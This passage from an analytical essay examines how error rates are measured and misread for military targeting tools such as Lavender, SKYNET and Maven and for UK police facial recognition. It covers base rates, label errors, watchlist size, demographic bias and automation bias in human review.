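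The evidence the staff used matters as much as the definition. Ynetnews describes the process as random sampling followed by confirmation of Lavender's predictions. If the staff confirmed the predictions using the files that had supplied the training labels, they and the model could have made the same mistakes, as in the last row of the earlier table. The staff also knew that Lavender had selected everyone in the sample. People trying to confirm that a man is a militant may accept less evidence than people who don't know which answer to expect.

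The sample was also taken before the army relied on the lists automatically, and a later change of threshold could raise the error rate. In a hypothetical case, a list made at a high threshold has 20,000 names and 90 per cent are right, so 2,000 are wrong. The army then lowers the threshold and adds 17,000 people, of whom 60 per cent are operatives. That adds 6,800 wrong names and raises the error rate for the full list of 37,000 to almost 24 per cent, even though the original check was accurate.

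The sample may also have missed another source of error. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred because an operative had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. A checker who read the operative's file would correctly mark him as Hamas, and the army could still bomb whoever had the phone. If the sample left such cases out, the share of strikes aimed at the wrong person would have been higher than 10 per cent even if the files contained no errors.

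The 10 per cent figure is best understood as the rate at which Lavender and its examiners disagreed, on one occasion and at one threshold. The examiners may have rejected some real operatives for lack of evidence, which would make the true error rate lower. The looser definition, the lower threshold and the borrowed phones would all make it higher, so on the officers' account it was probably above 10 per cent, though nobody outside the Israeli military can say by how much.

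### SKYNET and the seven couriers

More detail is public about an American attempt to find al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan from their phone records. The NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of top secret slides dated June 2012 and leaked by Edward Snowden, describes the attempt. Engineers at the National Security Agency started with seven phones that, according to their files, belonged to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They used some 80 features of calls and travel to look for similar behaviour among about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan. For example, the known couriers travelled more than most people, so their phones had used more mobile phone masts.

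To test a model, the engineers trained it on six of the seven phones and checked how highly it scored the seventh, repeating this with each phone held out in turn. For comparison, they drew 100,000 phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a target. Their first method scored each phone by its closeness to the average courier. At a setting that missed half of the couriers, it wrongly marked at least 20 per cent of the randomly drawn phones. They then tried a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and it did far better.

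The engineers also wanted more training examples. They searched intelligence reports from one NSA office for the word "courier", took the mobile numbers in them, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. The slides give these results:

| Training examples | False positives when half the couriers are missed | Phones already under surveillance in the top 500 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
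| None (random order) | 50% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Seven known couriers | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Known couriers and numbers from reports | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

The last two columns are for the whole population of 55 million phones. The engineers wrote that the 21 phones led them to believe they were "on the right track", and called their results preliminary.

A phone number in a report that contains the word "courier" may belong to a courier, a relative or someone who sold him a car. The engineers kept only the numbers with interesting travel, a trait that the model was supposed to discover. The new examples would therefore have similar travel, whoever owned the phones.

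"Under surveillance" is a loose label too. On average, 100 phones chosen at random would include 0.13 that were under surveillance. If that rate holds for the whole population, the NSA was already monitoring some 70,000 of the 55 million phones, and these cannot all have belonged to couriers. The 21 in the top 500 are many more than chance would produce, so the model had found something that these phones had in common. But the slides do not indicate whether the engineers removed the training phones before counting. If they left them in, some of the 21 may be phones that the model was trained on with the label "courier".

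In the slides, the highest score among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore went to one that the NSA thought was probably Ahmad Zaidan's. Zaidan was Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad and, according to Spyscape's *SKYNET*, was known for interviewing Osama bin Laden and the Taliban. The slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and an employee of Al Jazeera. He has denied belonging to either organisation. A journalist who visits militant leaders may well travel as their couriers do, so the model could have described his movements correctly and still have been wrong about him. An evaluation that used the NSA's file as the correct answer would have counted his high score as a success.

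### The statisticians' criticism and what the slides support

The slides drew heavy criticism in 2016, after Ars Technica published an analysis of them. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) and Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* both reported that an error rate of 0.18 per cent could mean about 99,000 people were wrongly marked. The arithmetic is correct, and the lower rate of 0.008 per cent gives 4,400. At that lower rate, if Pakistan had 100 couriers and the model found half of them, only about 1 in 90 marked phones would belong to a courier.

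But the totals of 99,000 and 4,400 people come from the setting that catches half of the couriers, which the engineers used to compare models. The slides do not show that the NSA marked either number of people. On the full population, the engineers examined the 500 highest scores, which can include at most 500 false positives. *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016) reports the claim that thousands of innocent people may have been mislabelled, but also notes that many people doubted the NSA would make so crude an error. The slides describe a search for phones worth monitoring and do not mention strikes.

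Patrick Ball, a statistician who directs research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, said there were very few known terrorists with which to train and test the model. He also said that if the NSA had used the same records to train and test it, the agency's assessment of the fit was worthless. Boing Boing (2016) reported this possibility as fact, writing that the engineers had run the training data back through the system instead of holding back some known terrorists. The slides contradict this, showing that the engineers held out each courier's phone in turn.

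Ball's conditional version may still apply to the ordinary phones. The slides mention 100,000 random phones in the training step but do not make clear whether the engineers measured false positives on a separate set. A random forest can fit its training examples very closely, so it would seldom flag a phone labelled ordinary in its training data. If the engineers used the same phones for training and testing, the false positive rate on new phones could be well above 0.18 per cent.

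His point about the small number of couriers is correct regardless of what the engineers did with the rest. With only seven examples, each courier changes the measured detection rate by 14 percentage points. If the model had found four of the seven, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of couriers it would find in general would run from 18 to 90 per cent. Even that interval assumes the seven were a random sample, but they were couriers the NSA had already detected and may have been more careless than others.

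Treating the owners of all 100,000 random phones as innocent is also a label error, but a minor one that makes the model look less accurate than it is. If 550 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, a sample of 100,000 would contain one on average. At 0.008 per cent, the model marks only eight phones in that sample, so if one of those eight belonged to a real courier, the apparent error rate would be noticeably too high.

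### What independent labels would settle

A fair audit of a system like Lavender would start with a written definition of a combatant and a random sample of the people the system marked. Reviewers would judge each person without knowing the system's score, from evidence, such as captured membership records or interviews with neighbours, that had not gone into the training labels. Some people the system had not marked should be mixed in, so that reviewers could not tell from the selection whom the system had marked.

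Having two reviewers label each person would also allow an estimate of the error in the new labels. If each reviewer is wrong at a rate e, independently of the other, they will disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of the cases. Disagreement on 18 per cent would suggest that each reviewer is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Reviewers who rely on the same informant will make the same mistakes, so the estimate would be too low.

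Measuring precision takes only a few hundred marked people, as the earlier table shows. Estimating how many operatives the system missed takes more work, because most unmarked people are civilians. If reviewers examined 1,000 of a million unmarked people and found 10 operatives, the number missed could be anywhere from about 5,000 to 18,000. Of the 500 phones SKYNET ranked highest, 479 were not already under surveillance. Someone with access to the NSA's records could have investigated a random 100 of those to find out whether their users were couriers or only people who travel a lot.

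Militaries do not get such labels automatically from their strikes. The national security blog emptywheel argues that the CIA often lacked reliable sources on whom its drones had killed and classed many of the dead simply as "military aged males", so the NSA's models were almost certainly never corrected for the mistakes. This is an inference about secret procedures. But if an army records a dead man as a militant because he was on its list, and engineers later use that record as a training label, any mistake in the list enters the training data and makes similar mistakes more likely.

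Independent labels would still leave open who should count as a combatant. Reviewers could partly avoid this problem by recording what each person did, such as driving an ambulance, guarding a ministry or firing rockets, instead of whether that person was a militant. Lawyers could then apply the Red Cross's definition or the American one to the same records, and readers could see how much of the error rate came from the software and how much from the definition.

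## Whether published error rates describe the errors made in use

Police face recognition avoids most of these labelling problems, because officers can usually establish who a person is. British forces also publish counts of faces, alerts and mistakes, so researchers can compare test results with errors in the street. The published error rates range from over 90 per cent of alerts, in trials in 2017 and 2018, to one in several hundred thousand faces today. The software improved in between, but much of the difference arises because the first figure divides mistakes by alerts and the second divides them by all faces scanned.

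### How most alerts can be wrong when few people are flagged

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 50 of them are on the watchlist. The system recognises 80 per cent of those 50 and wrongly matches 0.5 per cent of everyone else. It raises 40 correct alerts and about 500 false ones, so 93 per cent of its alerts are wrong, even though 99.5 per cent of the people who are not on the list walk past without triggering one.

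If p is the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, T the true positive identification rate and F the false positive identification rate, then

precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

When p is tiny, F has to be tinier still before most alerts are right. Here is the same invented crowd with better and better software:

| False positive identification rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
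|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40 | 500 | 93% |
| 0.1% | 40 | 100 | 71% |
| 0.01% | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| 0.0003% | 40 | 0.3 | under 1% |

The trials of 2017 and 2018 resembled the first row. A campaigner who said nine in ten alerts were wrong and a police force that said it had wrongly flagged very few passers-by could both be right about the same day.

A later result shows the same effect. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reports that University of Essex researchers observed six Metropolitan Police trials in Soho, Romford and Stratford, and found that only 8 of 42 matches were correct. The other 34, or 81 per cent, were wrong. But even if only 5,000 people had passed the cameras at each trial, the 34 wrong matches would be about one person in 900.

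The share of alerts that are wrong also depends on how many of the people passing the camera are on the watchlist. On a day when none of them are, every alert is false, however good the software is.

### The effect of a longer watchlist

If comparing a face with one watchlist image produces a false match with probability f, the chance of at least one false match against N images is 1 − (1 − f)^N. When that chance is small, it is close to N × f, so doubling the list roughly doubles the false alerts.

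Error rates for unlocking a phone don't apply to police face recognition on the street, because a phone makes one comparison and police software compares each passer-by with everyone on a watchlist. At one false match per 1,000 comparisons, a passer-by would match an average of two strangers on a list of 2,000. Police software needs a rate closer to one in 100 million.

A longer list adds correct alerts only if the extra people are likely to pass the camera. Adding ten thousand names from the other end of the country would produce almost nothing but false matches. Garbett (2026) found in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that nearly every Metropolitan Police watchlist was larger than the one before. Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the force to stop using the technology, suspects that officers keep adding names to a standard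 list. In 2023 the Assembly was told that each list was compiled with the purpose and location of the deployment in mind.

### The test of Corsight Apollo 4

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) is the most detailed public test of a live system in Britain. It covers the software that Essex Police use and relies on video from the summer of 2022, when 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) walked past police cameras on Oxford Street, at Piccadilly Circus and in Cardiff, about ten times each. About 132,000 members of the public also walked past, which gave the software a realistic workload, but the testers discarded matches to them because nobody knew who they were.

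The laboratory replayed the video through the Corsight software. It measured correct identifications by adding the volunteers' photographs to a watchlist of about 180,000 police custody images. It then removed those photographs to measure false identifications, since any match to a volunteer would have to be wrong.

| Threshold | True positive identification rate | False alerts | False positive identification rate, 180,000 images | Estimate for 18,000 images | Estimate for 1,800 images |
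|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1.20% | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | 0.00% | under 1 in 20,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |

Essex uses a threshold of 55. The figures most people quote for the software are the 89 per cent in that row and a false positive identification rate of 0.017 per cent (1 in 5,700) with a watchlist of 18,000 images. The laboratory estimated the second figure by taking the rate it observed with the large watchlist, seven false alerts in almost 4,000 walks, and dividing it by ten.

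Those seven alerts came from only three people. Only one of the 60 Black women had a false alert, so the group's rate of 0.83 per cent means that the software wrongly matched her on half of her walks, producing five of the seven alerts. Without her, the overall rate would have been about 0.05 per cent instead of 0.17. In a test of this size, a few people who happen to look like someone on the list can account for most of the false alerts.

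The 89 per cent rate comes from favourable conditions. The volunteers' watchlist photographs were taken on the day of their walks, in even light and without glasses, whereas a real custody photograph may be years old. The testers also asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones while walking towards the camera. Even so, the rate varied from 84 per cent on one day in Oxford Street to 93 per cent at Piccadilly Circus.

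A live test at the same threshold gave a much lower figure. University of Cambridge researchers found that the system identified 50.7 per cent of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that 188 actors walked past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford. The cameras, setting and watchlist photographs all differed from those in the laboratory's test, and nobody has shown which difference caused the gap.

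The estimated number of wanted people the system misses depends on which detection rate is used. In 2026 Essex recorded 173 alerts over about four months. If each alert correctly identified a different wanted person, the system missed about 20 others at a detection rate of 89 per cent, or about 170 at 50.7 per cent.

### The test of the national database tool

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a separate test of retrospective searches using Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan, the software that searches the Police National Database. The testers compared good photographs of the same 401 volunteers, some of them selfies and phone pictures, with a database of about 180,000 images. They ran 3,513 searches for people who were in that database and 3,914 for people who were not.

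With no threshold, the right person came top in all but three of the 3,513 searches. But with no threshold every search returns somebody, including a search for a person who isn't in the database. Once the testers applied thresholds, they found this trade-off:

| Threshold | Right person returned | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
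| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |

The 99 per cent that Ritchie and Gray quoted for police database searches therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same setting. In this test, at the setting that gave a 99 per cent identification rate, one in ten searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a false match.

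The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the one in the test. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, put it at more than 19 million custody photographs. By the formula above, a false positive rate of 0.2 per cent against 180,000 images becomes roughly 19 per cent against 19 million, and a rate of 2.7 per cent becomes about 94 per cent. These estimates are rough, because the test database contained equal numbers of white, Asian and Black people and the real one does not, and because the formula assumes that false matches are spread evenly, when lookalikes cluster. But a police officer who searches for someone who isn't in the database should expect to see plausible but false matches.

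The test photographs also don't resemble the worst images that police search with. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) warns that accuracy is much lower, and harder to measure, for surveillance images of people who aren't cooperating.

### Which groups the errors fall on

The rate of 5.5 per cent for Black subjects is nearly 140 times the rate of 0.04 per cent for white subjects. That ratio is very imprecise because the standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate itself, which happens when a single person accounts for every false match. A large gap clearly exists, though, since chance would produce one like it less than once in a thousand tests.

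In a retrospective search, the harm from a false match falls on the person in the database, who may become a suspect. That person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the picture, so who is harmed also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated who would be falsely matched if searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. Black women made up about 1 per cent of those arrests, but at a threshold of 0.7 they would make up 9 per cent of the false top candidates. White men would still be the largest group, at 29 per cent, because police would search for so many of them.

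Wilding and Boffey report that police forces lobbied to keep using the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The Telegraph's *Facial recognition cameras ‘more likely to wrongly flag black and Asian people’* (2025) reports that the Home Office has since bought a new algorithm that it says has no statistically significant bias.

"No statistically significant bias" can mean that the groups have similar error rates, or that there were too few errors to compare them. In the Corsight test at threshold 55, the differences in false positives between groups were not significant, but only three people had false alerts. At threshold 40, where errors were common enough to compare, the false positive rate was 10.2 per cent for Black women and 0.2 per cent for white women. The difference may disappear at 55, or errors may become too rare for a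 test with 401 people to detect it.

Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) goes too far in claiming that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. The laboratory found significant differences at thresholds of 50 and below, and Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people misidentified in the Cambridge study were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the participants. If false matches occurred at random among participants, at least four of the six would be Black about 4 per cent of the time.

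The Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts in 2024–25 are harder to interpret because it matters who was in the crowds scanned. Eight involved people who were Black or from other ethnic minorities, according to The Telegraph. If half of the people scanned belonged to those groups, chance alone would produce eight or more about 5 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent did, the figure would be about 17 per cent. Garbett argues that the force uses the cameras disproportionately in areas with more Black, Asian and mixed-race residents.

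Rates of correct identification also vary between groups, and the group identified most often differs between software. Corsight identified Black men most often (94 per cent, against 86 for white men). The laboratory did not find this difference significant, and some of it arose because more Black volunteers attended on the day with the best results. The Cambridge researchers found a significant difference, with Black participants identified more often. At its strictest setting, the database tool identified white men more often than Black men (90 per cent against 83). An offender's chance of being caught therefore depends partly on which software the police use.

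### NIST's results and the street

According to the University of Reading article, the leading algorithms in NIST's evaluation have slightly higher false positive rates for non-white faces, though still below 0.5 per cent. Overall, they miss under 1 per cent of people when false positives are held at 0.3 per cent. These results are very good for searching a database, but a false positive rate of 0.3 per cent would be far too high for a street camera. At that rate, the 3.1 million faces that the Metropolitan Police scanned in 2024–25 would have produced 9,300 false alerts.

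The force recorded ten false alerts, so it must use a much stricter threshold, face a much easier problem, or both. With a stricter threshold, the software will miss a larger share of people than NIST's headline rate. A buyer can't combine NIST's miss rate with the police's false alert rate, because the two were measured at different thresholds and on different databases.

Essex relied partly on a NIST result when it chose its supplier. In *Equality impact assessment*, Jennings (2026), the officer who authorises the force's deployments, cites a 2022 test of an earlier Corsight algorithm. The testers set the threshold so that one in 1,000 pairs of different white men would falsely match. At that setting, the false match rate was 0.11 per cent for Black women and 0.05 per cent for white women, the highest and lowest of the four groups. Jennings calculates the difference as 6 in 10,000.

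The difference between two small error rates is always small, but here one rate is more than twice the other. More importantly, the setting was about 100,000 times looser than the one Essex needs in the street, so similar error rates at that setting are weak evidence of similar rates at threshold 55.

### Counts from the street

Three police forces have recorded few false alerts from live facial recognition. The last column gives the highest true rate of false alerts that is still reasonably consistent with each count (the upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval).

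| Force and period | Faces scanned | False alerts recorded | Recorded rate | Highest rate the count allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | 3.1 million | 10 | 1 in 310,000 | 1 in 180,000 |
| Greater Manchester, to May 2026 | 641,533 | 1 | 1 in 640,000 | 1 in 135,000 |
| Essex, to August 2025 | 2,586,230 | 4 | 1 in 650,000 | 1 in 280,000 |
| Essex, April to July 2026 | about 353,000 | 0 | none | 1 in 118,000 |

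The last row uses the chance of no false alerts in n scans, which is (1 − p)^n if the true rate is p. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so no false alerts in 353,000 scans is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 353,000.

Greater Manchester Police wrote in *Freedom of Information Request Reference No* (2026) that its false alert rate was higher than that of forces with no false alerts. The counts are too small to support that ranking, since Essex's count of zero is compatible with a slightly higher underlying rate than Greater Manchester's count of one. The force also claims in the letter that all groups are equal on the system, but its single false alert, which involved a white British person, is not evidence for or against that.

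None of these rates measures how often police stop someone needlessly. Garbett counts 925 people in London whom police stopped in 2025 after an alert and then let go without further action, compared with 1,130 arrests. If the Metropolitan Police's count of false alerts is roughly right, nearly all of those 925 were correct matches. Someone on the watchlist because of a court order, for example, may be doing nothing wrong when police stop them.

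### Why the test predicted 62 false alerts and Essex found none

Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* relays a company announcement that the force scanned 353,000 faces in 22 deployments without a false match. At the test rate of one false match per 5,700 faces, about 62 would be expected.

Most of that difference comes from the size of the watchlist. The rate of 1 in 5,700 is for a watchlist of 18,000 images, but the deployments Essex Police listed used between 1,872 and 2,645. With about 2,200 images, the test predicts roughly 8 false alerts instead of 62.

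The result of zero is still below the predicted 8, and if 8 were the true average, zero would occur about once in 3,000 tries. But the prediction depends heavily on one woman, who set off five of the seven false alerts. Without her, the prediction falls to about 2, and zero would occur 11 per cent of the time.

Several other things may have helped. After three false alerts in August 2025, Essex began to reject small or blurred faces, and Corsight said it had improved the algorithm. The test also used a watchlist that was one-third Black and one-third Asian, with a mixed group of volunteers. If the people on Essex's streets and watchlists are mostly white, the test will overestimate the number of false matches. The force does not normally record the make-up of its watchlists, so outsiders cannot check this.

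The earlier record gives a larger sample but is less reliable. Jennings reports four false alerts in 2,586,230 faces over 76 deployments, with about 2,000 people on the average watchlist. The test results would predict about 50 false alerts. But Essex's website gives the same four alerts and 76 deployments with "more than 108,000 faces scanned", for which the test results would predict about 2. Depending on which total is right, the system produced either about a twelfth as many false alerts as predicted or about twice as many.

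The larger total, 2.6 million, also looks odd. By February 2025 the force had made 383,356 match attempts in 38 deployments, or about 10,000 each, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025). To reach 2.6 million, the later deployments would have had to average nearly 58,000 each, and none of those listed for 2026 exceeded 33,000. One possible reason is double counting, because Corsight's software logs appearances, and someone who steps behind a bus or passes two cameras can appear more than once. The laboratory merged such repeats before it calculated its rates. If a force does not, its totals will be too high and its error rate too low.

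Essex's website also describes the chance of a false alert as "less than 0.2%", or fewer than one per 57,000 faces, but these are different rates. One in 57,000 is about 0.002 per cent, while 0.17 per cent is the rate for a watchlist a hundred times longer.

### How a false match comes to light

Essex Police counts an alert as false when the operator who reviews it, or an officer who speaks to the person, decides that the software matched the wrong person. If the operator wrongly agrees with the software and the person walks away before an officer speaks to them, the force records a correct alert.

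Of the 173 alerts in 2026, 143 led officers to intervene. The other 30 may have been repeated alerts for the same people, or alerts for people who disappeared into the crowd, but no identity check confirmed those matches. If all 30 were false, which is unlikely, the false alert rate would be about 1 in 12,000 and precision would fall from 100 to 83 per cent. The published figures for one deployment also include an incorrect intervention but no incorrect alerts, which is hard to reconcile with the force's own definition.

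Missed people are much harder to find. Essex looked for them once, after its first false alert in October 2024, by replaying the day's footage at a threshold of 40 instead of 55. The live system had raised five alerts, one of them false. The replay produced those five and four more, which appeared to match people on the watchlist, though officers could not be certain. If they did match, the live system had found four of the eight people on the watchlist whom the replay found. This is close to the Cambridge result, but eight people are far too few to confirm it, and the replay would not have found anyone who scored below 40.

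The case for threshold 55 depends on the value of the extra matches a lower threshold would produce. Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, told Essex that a threshold of 51 would raise identifications by 1.7 percentage points and false alarms by 0.23, and that this was not necessarily worth it. The false alarm figure is for 180,000 images. Scaled to Essex's watchlists, it comes to about ten extra false alerts in 353,000 scans, while the lower threshold would identify between three and six more wanted people.

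A higher threshold would not have prevented all of the force's known mistakes. The second false alert of August 2025 scored 55.19, just above the threshold in use. The third scored 75.46, although the laboratory had found no false alerts above 61. The laboratory's watchlist photographs all showed people facing the camera, while the watchlist photograph in this alert was a side view of a missing child. The website attributes all four false alerts to poor-quality images, but Jennings describes one of the images as reasonable in quality and another as well above the recommended file size.

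### How engineers score detections in military images

To calculate average precision, the usual score in research on military images, a tester ranks all the detections by confidence and notes the precision each time the software finds another real target. In an invented test with five trucks, the software makes seven detections:

| Rank | Correct? | Trucks found so far | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|
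| 1 | Yes | 1 of 5 | 100% |
| 2 | Yes | 2 of 5 | 100% |
| 3 | No | 2 of 5 | 67% |
| 4 | Yes | 3 of 5 | 75% |
| 5 | No | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 6 | No | 3 of 5 | 50% |
| 7 | Yes | 4 of 5 | 57% |

In the simplest version, average precision is the mean of the precision values at the four correct detections and a zero for the truck that the software never found, which gives (100 + 100 + 75 + 57 + 0)/5, or about 66 per cent. This figure is neither the share of trucks found nor the share of reports that are right. A user who accepts all seven detections finds 80 per cent of the trucks, and 57 per cent of those detections are correct. A user who accepts only the top two finds 40 per cent of the trucks and gets no false alarms.

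Average precision lets researchers compare models without choosing a confidence threshold, but a soldier has to use one. It also depends only on the order of the detections, so halving every confidence score would leave it unchanged. It therefore doesn't show the sort of overconfidence that the US Air Force found in its missile detector.

Average precision also depends on how much empty ground the test includes. Suppose the tester adds some countryside without trucks and the software makes three more false detections there, all ranked between the second and third above. Average precision falls to 57 per cent, although the software has not changed. Most published test sets consist of pictures chosen because they contain targets, so scores on them are likely to be too optimistic for a drone that spends hours over empty fields.

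Counting false alarms per square kilometre avoids this problem. Multiplying that rate by the area a sensor covers in an hour gives the number of false alarms analysts receive each hour. Maven reportedly produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre in Ukraine. At that rate, a drone that surveys 200 square kilometres an hour would give its analysts 2,000 false alarms an hour, or one every 1.8 seconds. A detector with one false alarm per ten square kilometres would give them 20 an hour.

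To calculate precision from a false-alarm rate per square kilometre, an analyst needs to know how common the targets are. If there is one truck per 20 square kilometres, a detector that finds 80 per cent of trucks and raises 0.1 false alarms per square kilometre will report 0.04 real trucks per square kilometre. Its precision is therefore about 29 per cent. The same calculation applies to watchlists, with the number of people in place of area.

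A detector's error rate on video depends on whether detections are counted by frame or by object. For example, two detectors might be tested on the same 100 trucks, each visible for 300 frames. The first marks every truck in 180 of its 300 frames, so an analyst will probably notice them all. The second marks 60 of the trucks in all their frames and never finds the other 40. Both have a detection rate of 60 per cent when scored by frame, but when scored by truck, the first finds 100 per cent and the second finds 60 per cent.

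Scoring by object requires a rule for when an object counts as found, and a lenient rule increases false alarms as well as correct detections. If a system mistakes a rock for a truck in 1 per cent of frames, independently each time, it has a 95 per cent chance of reporting a truck over 300 frames when the rule requires only one frame, and almost no chance when the rule requires three consecutive frames. In practice the errors aren't independent, because a rock that resembles a truck in one frame will usually resemble one in the next, so the stricter rule helps less than this calculation suggests.

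### What armed forces publish

No armed force is known to publish regular counts of detections and errors, as the Metropolitan Police does for alerts. The public has instead learned about military error rates from officials' remarks, journalists and leaks. The 25 per cent figure for the Air Force's missile detector came from a general's talk, Maven's 60 per cent from Pentagon data that Bloomberg obtained, and Lavender's 90 per cent from unnamed officers whose account the Israeli military disputes.

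Published error rates are rarely reported with the detection threshold or the mix of targets and background used to measure them. Maven's figure of ten false detections per square kilometre at least has a clear denominator, but it does not show how good the detector was without the share of real targets found at the same threshold. A higher threshold could have cut the false detections from ten per square kilometre to one, while causing the detector to miss an unknown number of additional tanks.

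## Whether human reviewers catch the mistakes

A false detection or false match harms someone only if people act on it. Defenders and critics of human review therefore disagree about what share of the software's errors reviewers let through, but neither side can usually give a figure.

### The arithmetic of review

If a system produces N outputs, a share e of them are wrong, and reviewers miss a share m of the wrong ones, then

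errors acted on = N × e × m.

Here are invented figures for a unit that buys better software:

| | Outputs | Share wrong | Share of errors missed | Errors acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 1,000 | 20% | 25% | 50 |
| Better software | 1,000 | 10% | 25% | 25 |
| Better software, errors harder to spot | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 50 |
| The same, with ten times the output | 10,000 | 10% | 50% | 500 |

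Better software can make the reviewer's job harder because its remaining mistakes are less obvious. In the third row, this added difficulty cancels the whole benefit of the better software.

Reviewers also reject some correct outputs. Even people who match faces for a living are commonly wrong 10 to 20 per cent of the time in ideal conditions, according to *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*. If a reviewer with a 15 per cent error rate checked 10,000 face matches, of which 50 were wrong (about the share the Metropolitan Police recorded in 2024–25), the reviewer would catch about 42 errors but reject about 1,490 correct matches, or about 35 for each error caught.

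Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is partly a sensible response to software that is usually right. Reviewers who learn that their objections are often mistaken have a good reason to stop objecting. A research review cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that people make more of these errors when the software is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies.

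### Experiments with aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, showed 9,000 adults in nine countries a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and asked them whether it was friendly or hostile. Participants then usually received a recommendation from a supposed teammate, described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

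Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate of switching rose from 20 per cent among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI to 25 per cent among those in the middle, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. These rates include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers on five practice pictures, when guessing would give 2.5, so most had little ability to check the advice themselves.

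In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants from the public, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to settle the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public did so in 9 per cent. The AI's advice was wrong in only about half of the trials in these rounds. When it was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

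Those switching rates understate how many of the AI's errors would get through, because a person who misjudges the aircraft and then gets the same wrong answer from the AI also lets the error pass. In practice rounds, cadets were wrong 23 per cent of the time and the public 48 per cent. Combining these errors with the cases where people switched to the AI's wrong answer suggests that cadets would miss about 31 per cent of the AI's mistakes and the public about 66 per cent. This is a rough estimate, since the practice rounds had no time limit.

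Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45 per cent is probably much too high. It counts anyone who did not switch after correct advice as having rejected it, and this appears to include people who already agreed with the AI, such as a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI confirmed it. The total of 516 cadet trials is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (about 524), including those in which the AI and the cadet agreed.

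Training may explain why the cadets were misled less often than the public, but the study cannot prove this, because the cadets took the test three years later and were better at the task. The difference in how often they were misled remained after an adjustment for practice scores. Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as thoroughly tested as for one described as still in testing, which suggests good judgement. The young public barely distinguished between the two.

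### Judging a face after seeing the computer's answer

Earlier decisions also influence people who are matching faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how alike two faces were. Volunteers who saw an earlier decision about the pair shifted their ratings towards it, by about as much when it came from a person as when it came from a computer. A second human reviewer who can see the first one's verdict is therefore not an independent check either. A follow-up by Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the influence grew when masks hid part of the face.

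Telling people to ignore a computer's answers does not stop those answers from influencing them. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment in which a fictitious algorithm labelled 60 per cent of pairs of faces correctly and 20 per cent wrongly, and left the rest unresolved. Participants did better with correct labels and worse with wrong ones, even when told to disregard them. The newer study found that people rely on the software more when they are short of time.

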